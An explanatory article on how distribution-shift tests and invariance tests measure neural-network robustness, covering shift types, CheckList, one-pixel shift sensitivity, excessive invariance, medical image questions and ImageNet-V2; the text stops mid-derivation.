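# Robustness of neural networks to distribution shift: what shift tests and invariance tests measure, and where they mislead

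## What do distribution-shift tests and invariance tests ask of a network?

Robustness to distribution shift is the degree to which a neural network keeps its accuracy when the data it receives differ from the data it was trained on. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes these values in small steps so that the program's answers match, as often as possible, the labels people have given a set of examples, such as "cow" for one photograph and "camel" for another. A high score on these examples proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the network on them afterwards. The score on this test is the network's in-distribution accuracy, which people usually just call its accuracy.

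That score predicts later performance only if training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption. The distribution, P(X,Y), is how often each combination of an input X and its correct answer (the label) Y occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_test(X,Y).

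In standard tests, the training and test data usually come from the same distribution, because developers pool their data, shuffle it, and split it in two. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets held similar blends of writers. A high score on MNIST is therefore good evidence that a network will do well on more digits from that blend, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on digits from a group of writers somewhere else.

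The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup with a worse version of the problem. The company wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking. Age is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere.

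### What can change

The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), and the usual kinds of shift correspond to changes in these factors. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts, and proposed fixed definitions.

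In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while the relation P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs may then receive cartoons of them, for which the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog". In label shift, or prior probability shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while each label's typical inputs, P(X|Y), do not. If a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a network that learned to treat it as rare will miss cases. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input needs a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world news, where the correct label for the same article depends on where the newspaper is.

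The mix of subgroups can also change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats the data as a weighted blend of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions: P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is its share. In subpopulation shift, the shares change and the domains stay the same. One network in the paper, which identifies land use from satellite images, was right 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. Its accuracy would be about 53% on a test set drawn nine-tenths from the Americas and one-tenth from Africa, and about 35% with those shares reversed, even though the network is the same. Koh and colleagues therefore usually judge such cases by worst-group accuracy, here 32.8%. If a test domain had no share of the training data, as with a hospital that supplied no scans, the problem becomes generalising to a new domain.

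No network can withstand every shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a case where the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. The inputs would not reveal the swap, so no classifier could adapt to it from them alone. Every shift test therefore holds something fixed, most often P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the case where P(X) and P(Y|X) both change freely, and judged it impossible to solve at the time. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still uses this division, and seeks to bound a model's error on new data by its error on the old data plus a measure of the two shifts.

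### Pairs instead of data sets

An invariance test takes a single input x, applies a change T that preserves the correct label, and checks whether the network f gives the same output. The network is invariant to T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for the inputs in question. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied such tests to language software with a tool named CheckList. One test replaced place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial service changed its classification in 20.8% of cases. The paper also describes sensitivity tests, which change something relevant and check that the output changes accordingly. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

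A shift test compares accuracy on two data sets and needs correct labels for both, while an invariance test compares the two answers within a pair and needs no labels. Racharak (2025) points out in *Test It Before You Trust It* that an invariance test checks a relation between outputs, not whether either output is correct. If T preserved the label, at least one of two differing answers must be wrong, but two matching answers may both be wrong. Some test sets can be used for either test. With a thousand photographs and blurred copies of them, one can report accuracy on the copies or the share of pairs for which the answer stayed the same.

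### Cows and camels

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues, here with numbers added. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, and 95% of the training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand. In the rest, the backgrounds are swapped. One classifier uses only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and is wrong 10% of the time on either background. On held-out pictures from the same collection, the background classifier scores 95% and the shape classifier 90%. In a new region where only half the pictures have the usual pairing, the background classifier falls to 50%, which is chance, while the shape classifier stays at 90%. A developer who had only the held-out scores would have chosen the classifier that does worse in the new region.

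| | Accuracy, 95% match | Accuracy, 50% match | Accuracy on mismatched pictures | Same answer after swapping grass and sand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background classifier | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape classifier | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The background classifier's accuracy equals the match rate, so it is more accurate than the shape classifier whenever that rate is above 90%. The last column is the invariance test. It detects the background classifier's reliance on background without labels or new photographs from the other region, but it does not detect that the shape classifier is wrong about one animal in ten.

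On these numbers, a network with access to both cues would do no better on the training distribution than the background classifier. If shape errors are independent of the background, then when the two cues disagree, the odds are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or 19 to 9, in favour of the background. The rule with the fewest expected errors on the training distribution therefore follows the background in every conflict, so it is equivalent to the background classifier. Training can work as intended and still produce a network that relies on the shortcut.

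This shift can be correctly described in two ways. The mix of four subgroups (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand) has changed, but P(Y|X) has not, because the whole picture still determines the animal. Hu and colleagues would call it conditional shift, because they look only at the irrelevant feature, and the probability of "cow" given grass has dropped from 95% to 50%.

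In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It identified a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A network misclassified 19% of animal pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so they doubted that differences in label frequency explained the gap.

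Hu and colleagues also showed that rankings can change with real networks. They trained six networks to predict gender from portraits, using a training set in which hair colour was correlated with gender and a test set in which that correlation did not hold. Average accuracy fell from 99% to 28%, which is worse than guessing. The network with the lowest in-distribution accuracy ranked second under the shift, but all six had originally scored between 98.7% and 99.8%, so the first ranking rested on small differences. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example of animals and backgrounds into synthetic data to test training methods designed to ignore shortcuts. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases across three training environments, and the background signal is a hundred times larger than the animal signal.

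### From 2009 to the current suites

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) proposed an early suite of invariance tests. They tested hidden units, the small components inside a network whose combined activity produces its output. For each unit, they set a threshold that random inputs crossed about 1% of the time. Then they found inputs that excited the unit strongly, altered them slightly, and measured how often the unit still crossed the threshold. The invariance score was this rate divided by the rate for random inputs, so a unit could not score well just by responding to everything. The inputs were computer-drawn stripes and real video, with neighbouring frames as the altered versions.

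In one type of network, the score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, so the units counted still responded to roughly 19% of the altered inputs instead of 11%. Another type improved only modestly with depth. The drawn and filmed tests gave similar results for sideways movement but matched less closely for rotation. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weaker match to turning the camera by hand, which introduced other small changes into the film.

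Torralba and Efros (2011) gave the best-known early demonstration of shift between data sets in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a classifier to guess which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, even though most of the collections were meant to sample the visual world broadly. One of the twelve was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the internet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. ImageNet became a common training set and benchmark for image recognition, and many later shift tests are variations on it.

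Torralba and Efros then trained car recognisers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. The average score was 53.4% on the collection a recogniser was trained on and 27.5% on the others. (The score is average precision, which is higher when pictures with cars are ranked above pictures without.) The recognisers were support vector machines, an older method, so this weakness is not unique to neural networks. Some recognisers did better on other collections than on their own. One trained on ImageNet to recognise people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on the other collections, partly because two of those were easy for almost every recogniser. A gap between scores on two test sets can therefore reflect how hard each set is, as well as how much it differs from the training data.

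Researchers have since built shifted test sets in five main ways. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) includes most of the examples here among its test sets.

- Recollecting: gather fresh examples for the same categories, as in ImageNet-V2.
- Staging: photograph objects under backgrounds and viewpoints chosen in advance, as in ObjectNet.
- Filtering: keep only items that an existing model finds hard, as in ImageNet-A, with 7,500 images from 200 categories.
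- Distorting: add noise, blur or artificial weather to existing items, as in CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 distortions at five strengths.
- Splitting by source: train on some hospitals, cameras or regions and test on others, as in WILDS.

Distorting items gives a synthetic shift. The other four leave the items unmodified and give natural shifts. Results on a benchmark also depend on which data sets it includes. Koh and colleagues admitted a data set to WILDS only if its shift caused a substantial drop in accuracy. They left out data sets that did not meet this standard, including driving scenes from different places and restaurant reviews by different users. An average over WILDS therefore does not estimate how much harm a typical change of source does.

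Current test suites apply the same methods to newer systems. Many test vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) traces these tests back to the older work on corrupted images and criticizes them for mostly testing perception rather than reasoning. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) follows that older approach, applying visual distortions of varying severity. *OODBench* (2026) automates the separation of unfamiliar data from familiar data. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) builds a separate test for each model, partly from questions where an irrelevant change to the prompt changes that model's answer.

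*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robots under 22 shifts that are present from the start and 20 that occur while the robot is working. The shifts that occurred while the robot was working lowered performance by an average of 26.5 percentage points across 17 control systems. Most benchmarks for vision-language models, however, still test on data from the same distribution as the training sets, and few systematically vary the wording of their prompts, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026).

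## How do invariance tests work, and can a network pass one for the wrong reason?

In an invariance test, the tester chooses a transformation, argues that it leaves the correct label unchanged, applies it to a set of items, compares the network's answers on each original and its altered copy, and reports how often the two agree. No later step checks the argument about the label, so if the transformation does change the correct label of some items, the test lowers a network's score for changing its answer on them and raises it for keeping an answer that is now wrong.

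With pictures, it is often easy to argue that a change preserves the correct label. A photograph of a golf ball still shows a golf ball after a shift of one pixel. This is harder to argue with text. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, altered about 200 short reviews with simple rules. One rule was meant to reorder words without changing the meaning, but it turned "the script kicks in" into "script the kicks in". The sentiment probably stays the same, but people don't write like that, so a changed answer here is weaker evidence of a fault that users would encounter.

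The tester also has to decide what counts as the same answer. The obvious choice is the same label. In their CheckList tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so that near-ties between labels would not dominate the result.

When there are many allowed transformations, such as shifts in different directions, there are two ways to summarise the results. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define both:

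- Average consistency is the probability that f(x) = f(T(x)) for a random item x and a random allowed transformation T.
- Worst-case consistency is the share of items for which f(x) = f(T(x)) under every allowed T. They call this adversarial robustness.

Worst-case consistency can never exceed average consistency, and the gap can be large. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, a vision network trained on a very large image collection. With one-pixel shifts, the average consistency of its labels was 97.6% and the worst-case consistency was 93.5%. With nine-pixel shifts, the figures were 95.9% and 84.2%, so a random shift rarely changed the label, but about one image in six had at least one shift that did. Allowing more transformations can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so two such scores are comparable only if the testers allowed the same set.

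### Consistency and accuracy

Let a be a network's accuracy on the original items, a′ its accuracy on the altered items, and c its average consistency. Suppose there are n pairs. Write r = 1 if the network is right about the original and 0 if it is wrong, and r′ likewise for the altered copy. Then a − a′ is the sum of r − r′ over all pairs, divided by n. When the two answers in a pair match, both are right or both are wrong, because the correct label is the same, so r − r′ = 0. Only pairs with differing answers can contribute, each adds at most 1 in either direction, and they make up a share 1 − c of the total. Therefore

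|a − a′| ≤ 1 − c.

A network with 90% accuracy and 95% consistency must score between 85% and 95% on the altered items, so high consistency rules out a large drop in accuracy under that transformation.

Similar accuracies on the two sets do not guarantee high consistency. Two right answers always match, and the share of pairs with two right answers is at least a + a′ − 1, so c is at least that high too. If a network scores 80% on both sets, its consistency can be anywhere from 60% to 100%. At 60%, it has gone from right to wrong on a fifth of the items and from wrong to right on another fifth, which leaves its accuracy unchanged.

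Some papers report only the accuracies. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the answer options in 175 medical questions with images, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, a net gain of eight questions. At least eight answers must have changed, but the true number could be much higher. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) introduces its test as a check that answers stay the same, but its robustness score is a′, the share of altered items the model answers correctly.

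A classifier that labels every picture "cow" has perfect label consistency (c = 1) under any transformation, but its accuracy is only the share of cows in the test set. Less extreme versions of this problem appear in real comparisons. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, a network called AFC had higher label consistency than DINOv2 under one-pixel shifts (99.1% against 97.6%) but much lower accuracy (74.9% against 84.1%).

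### One-pixel shifts

Small shifts of an image make a good case study because many networks seem to have invariance to them built in. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. If the image moves, the map moves with it, and the sum of its values stays the same.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the worst cases, a one-pixel change altered the network's top answer almost 30% of the time. They applied the same kind of change to every image and did not search for one that would fool the network.

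How often a network changed its answer after a one-pixel shift depended heavily on how the image pairs were made, so a one-pixel consistency score reflects the method as well as the network. One method cut two squares from the same photograph, one pixel apart, much as developers crop pictures during training. A version of ResNet-50 changed its answer for 6% of these pairs, and a version from another software library did so for 14%. Another method shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background at two positions one pixel apart. The same two networks then changed their answers for 20% and 29% of pairs.

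Azulay and Weiss traced the failure to subsampling. Most convolutional networks discard some positions in their maps to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a certain part of an object is exactly at the centre of its view, and the network keeps only the even positions. Shifting the part from an even pixel to an odd one then removes the response, so the sum changes. Exact invariance therefore holds only for shifts that are multiples of the total subsampling factor. For the network InceptionResNetV2 this factor is 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600.

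The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the signal before discarding values. This works in a purely linear system, but neural networks are not linear. In an example from the paper, a single spike becomes 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 after blurring. Keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if the spike starts one pixel to the side. Both sets add up to 8, but if the next step removes every value below 5, the sums become 0 and 6. Networks with added blurring still changed their answer about 15% of the time on the shrunken pictures.

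Developers train networks on randomly cropped, and so randomly shifted, copies of each picture, but Azulay and Weiss found that this taught invariance only for pictures that resembled the training set. The rate of changed answers was close to zero for the test pictures most like the training pictures, but nearly 30% for the least similar, even with the cropping method used in training. Consistency is therefore itself subject to distribution shift. ImageNet photographs tend to have a centred subject that fills the frame, so a consistency score measured on them will probably be too high for a camera that captures small or off-centre objects.

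Removing subsampling altogether made a small network perfectly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, and left it about as accurate as the version with subsampling. Azulay and Weiss thought this would take too much computation for larger pictures.

Six years later, Shifman and Weiss found that neither larger training sets nor redesigned networks had solved the problem. AFC guarantees the same output under cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. When a camera turns, however, one column leaves the picture and a new one enters. To test these realistic shifts, Shifman and Weiss used each network's internal summary of a picture to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures in the same class, then checked whether shifted copies led to the same match. At least one realistic one-pixel shift changed the match for about 10% of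 images with AFC and 38% with DINOv2. This is a strict test, since a tiny change can reorder pictures that are almost equally similar.

Their remedy does not change the network. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The rule does not need to find the object. One version, which multiplies the pixels by a fixed random pattern, raised DINOv2's worst-case consistency on the matching test from 62% to 95%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. This helps someone who needs stable outputs. But the network is exactly as sensitive to shifted pixels as before, so the higher score is not evidence that it has learned what a shift leaves unchanged.

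### Invariance inside the network

Researchers can also test for invariance in a network's features, before it produces an answer. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) treats a network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. If a transformation does not change the features, it cannot change the answer. But the answer can also stay the same when the features change, for instance because the classifier ignores the features that changed.

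To measure invariance inside the network, Kvinge and colleagues rotated each picture in steps of 45 degrees and calculated how far the features of the eight versions lay from their average. They then divided by the typical distance between the features of different pictures. Without this division, a network that gave every picture nearly the same features would look almost perfectly invariant. Goodfellow's 2009 score had a similar safeguard. For the final output, Kvinge and colleagues compared the probabilities the network gave to each label, without a similar division.

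Kvinge and colleagues used these measures to check whether learned invariance holds on shifted data. They compared networks trained on randomly rotated digits, networks with rotation built into their design, and untrained networks with random weights. On data from outside the training distribution, the features of the networks trained on rotated digits varied far less under rotation than those of the untrained networks, and only a little more than those of the networks with built-in rotation. The researchers concluded that learned invariance carries over mildly to such data.

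At the output, however, the untrained networks scored as the most invariant of the three, probably because an untrained network barely responds to its input, like a milder version of the "cow" classifier. The experiment used simple networks and only 50 pictures for each measurement, and for some comparisons the ranking depended on the choice of distance. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, found that internal invariance hardly changed when they retrained a network from different random weights, but did change with the data set and the transformation. A measurement for rotated digits is therefore a poor guide to rotated photographs or to digits of different sizes.

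### CheckList and metamorphic testing

CheckList combines invariance tests, sensitivity tests (called directional tests in the paper) and minimum functionality tests. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels, each aimed at one ability. Testers fill in a grid with abilities, such as vocabulary, negation and handling of names, on one side and the three kinds of test on the other. They then use templates such as "I didn't love the food", with slots for the verb and the noun, to produce hundreds of cases from one idea.

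Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on three commercial services that rate text as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Test | Kind | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Replace a person's name with another | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a negative phrase; rating should not rise | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
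| "The food is not poor" and similar | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

Microsoft's service did best on all three of the invariance and directional tests here, but failed every case with the negation at the end. Someone who ran only the invariance tests would have missed its worst fault. Ordinary accuracy may not reveal such faults either. BERT, a research model trained on film reviews, correctly classified 91.5% of the standard test sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the simple sentences in the last row.

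Some passes were weak evidence of fairness. The commercial services always rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, whichever group the sentence named. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test, not that they are fair.

The experienced team behind Microsoft's service spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate trial, 18 people each tested a model for two hours. Those with the full set of instructions and templates found an average of 6.2 bugs of at least moderate severity, while those without found 2.2. All 18 people wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the trial is not evidence about invariance tests in particular.

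Ribeiro and colleagues took the invariance and directional tests from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is hard to find out. Engineers run the program on two linked inputs and check a relation that must hold between the outputs.

A recent example comes from electricity grids, where operators have to decide how much each generator should produce at the lowest cost without breaking physical laws or equipment limits. The exact calculation is slow, so researchers train networks to approximate it. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, used the fact that the same grid can be written down in many ways. For example, moving a component to another row of the file doesn't change the grid. They defined 13 such changes. For each change T, they defined a map P that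 puts the outputs back in the original order and units, and checked whether the network f satisfies P(f(T(d))) = f(d) for a grid file d.

They checked whether the changes were valid more carefully than most. They gave an algebraic argument for each change and also solved samples of the original and altered problems with a conventional solver. On one grid, splitting a component into parts changed the cost of the solver's solution by about seven parts in a billion. This exceeded their limit of one part in a billion, so they left that case out.

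All 17 configurations Peng and Nair tested failed at least six of the 13 relations, and still failed at least four when the tolerance was a thousand times looser. Only two of the 17 were trained models. The other 15 had random weights and were used to check whether a design guarantees invariance, since a single failure proves that it doesn't. For the trained model GridSFM-Open, reordering the rows changed the cost implied by its output by a median of 23.4%. An accuracy score on files in one fixed order could not have revealed this sensitivity to row order. Peng and Nair traced some of the model's failures to the code that prepares its input, including an indexing bug.

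Two other results from Peng and Nair show that a network can be consistent without producing a usable answer. The trained version of GridSFM-Open was less consistent than versions with random weights in 55 of 60 comparisons. Peng and Nair warn against concluding that training made it worse, because networks with random weights can look consistent when their outputs are almost constant. They also trained four models on altered files as well as originals. The typical inconsistency fell in all four, but every prediction they evaluated still broke the physical constraints.

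A network that passes each test separately may also fail when the distortions are combined. A lane detector might cope with fog and with motion blur but fail when both are present. Three kinds of distortion at six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. Arif and colleagues ran only the tests with one or two distortions and trained a second model to predict the results for three and four. The second model's overall error was below 7%, and the approach needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network.

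### Too much invariance

An invariance test can detect a network that changes its answer when it should not. It cannot detect a network that keeps its answer when the correct one has changed, because the test only makes changes that are meant to leave the correct answer the same.

For *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts a picture into a list of numbers and can turn the list back into the picture, because no information is lost. To classify a picture, it uses only the first 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet category. The researchers combined the first 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first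 for all 1,000 categories. This worked with almost any pair of pictures.

The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, which is not unusually poor compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. Ordinary networks such as ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, but a step-by-step search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152. All these images came from a procedure with full access to the network, so the experiment does not show how often such cases occur in normal use.

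Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct label. Once a few features are enough for that, using the others does not improve the objective, even if people would consider them essential. For example, if a network can sort cows and camels by background, using the animal's shape as well would improve it little. Jacobsen and colleagues propose adding a term to the objective that penalises the network if the numbers it ignores could also be used to predict the label.

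Training a network for invariance can make the fault worse. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The usual defence trains the network to keep its answer the same under every change up to some size ε, called the robustness radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why this defence must fail if the radius is too large.

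For a picture x that the network classifies correctly, let ε* be the size of the smallest change after which people would say it shows something else, and let x₂ be the changed picture. If the radius ε is larger than ε*, then x₂ lies within it. A network that is robust across the whole radius must therefore give x₂ the same answer as x, and that answer is wrong.

A radius below ε* avoids this, but it gives the network no protection against larger changes, some of which leave the object perfectly recognisable. The usual measures of size compare pixels and match human judgement badly. In one ImageNet example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, and random noise of the same measured size was imperceptible, so no single radius can be right for both changes. They also prove that building a measure of size that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification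 task.

The researchers tested the argument on handwritten digits, the only image task on which networks had reached strong robustness of this kind. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest digit of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

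One defended network came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change within this limit. It gave the original label on 96% of the program's 100 digits, which would be an excellent score in an invariance test. But its answers matched the people's labels on only 63% of those digits, and on only 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was correct, but it rested on the false premise that no change within the limit alters the digit. No later step in the procedure checks that premise.

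The undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the program's digits that they had relabelled, compared with 8–27% for the defended networks, though most of those had not been designed for changes of this size. All the networks scored 99% on unaltered digits, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the difference. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because the standard digits are centred and cleaned up, so ambiguous shapes between a 3 and a 5 hardly occur among them. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks defended against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

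### Tests in which the answer should change

A natural fix is to add tests in which the correct answer does change. Someone can edit a test item just enough to change its correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a strict score gives credit only if the network is right about all of them. The "cow" classifier scores zero because it cannot be right about both a cow and a camel. A classifier that looks only at the background also scores zero if the edit replaces the animal and keeps the grass. Tramèr and colleagues point to similar work on language, in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible.

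A sensitivity test can catch a network that ignores its input only if the test requires a different answer. CheckList's "You are lame" test is weaker, and a network that gives every input the same rating would pass it.

Karanam and Bhargav ran both kinds of test on DistilBERT, a small language model. The model kept its answer in 96.5–100% of cases after changes to synonyms, spelling or word order. When they added a negation, which should have reversed the sentiment, it changed its answer in only 28.5% of cases. One would expect this contrast if the model's output depended on words like "good" and only slightly on "not". But the 28.5% is a rough figure at best. One rule produced "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which has no clear sentiment. The model's answer for that sentence changed from negative to positive, as the test required, yet the paper lists the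 change as a violation.

Another approach is to remove the evidence. Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six models on medical questions that come with an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a skin condition, then asked the same questions without the image. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal. Most of these questions evidently don't need the image because the text describes the patient in enough detail, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

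Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, which is what a model would score if it knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about the same without the image. When the team replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, so its advantage over guessing had come from the original set of options. It may have memorised some of the questions, which are available online, or learned which diagnosis tends to be correct among certain options.

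GPT-5 gained almost 29 percentage points from having the images, so this result does not show that the models ignore them. Guessing well is not a fault here either, because the instructions required an answer. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image, mainly because it often declined to answer, which is arguably the best response to a question about a missing X-ray. A removed-image test needs to count refusals separately, or the most cautious model will rank last.

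In their closest equivalent to a contrast set, Gu and colleagues kept the text and options of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They take this as a sign that the models rely on learned links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these explanations, because a model is marked wrong whether it repeats its original answer or misreads the new image. The share of questions on which the model repeated its original answer would distinguish them.

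## Does a lower score on a newly collected test set show that a network is fragile?

Gu and colleagues could not tell whether the models had ignored the replacement images or had more trouble reading them. A lower score on a newly collected test set is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a network scores 80% on its usual test set and 70% on a new one. The network may be fragile, meaning that it relies on features of the old pictures that the new ones lack. But the new pictures may also be harder for anyone to recognise, more of them may have doubtful labels, or the collectors may have chosen them in a way that lowers networks' scores. Any of these could contribute to the drop, and the scores alone are not enough to separate them. ImageNet-V2 is a good case to study because different teams have tested these explanations on the same drop.

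### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years. They kept the designs and settings that scored well, so some of the progress might have been specific to those pictures. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

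They took candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for ImageNet, and considered only those uploaded in a similar period. Many search results don't show the thing searched for, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one category, and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share of workers who selected a picture is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise it as that category.

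The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, so the team could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed among the original pictures in each category. They then drew ten new pictures per category to match. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. The team checked the result by hand, removed wrong labels, and had 10,000 pictures at the end.

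Accuracy on the new set was lower for every network, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows five of them.

| Network | Original test set | ImageNet-V2 | Rank on original | Rank on V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
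| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy to about five years of progress. The best network of 2018 had the correct label among its five best guesses for 96% of images in the original test set and 90% in the new one. The lower score is between the winning scores of ImageNet's 2013 and 2014 competitions.

The ranking, however, hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

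acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2

A network with 80% on the original set should therefore score about 68.6% on the new one, and a network with 60% about 46.4%. The better network loses 11.4 points and the worse one 13.6. (Similar lines appear for many other pairs of data sets.)

### Three parts of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three gaps. They used error rates, but the split is the same for accuracies. Let S be the original test pictures and D the distribution they came from, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new set. If A is a network's accuracy, then

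A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

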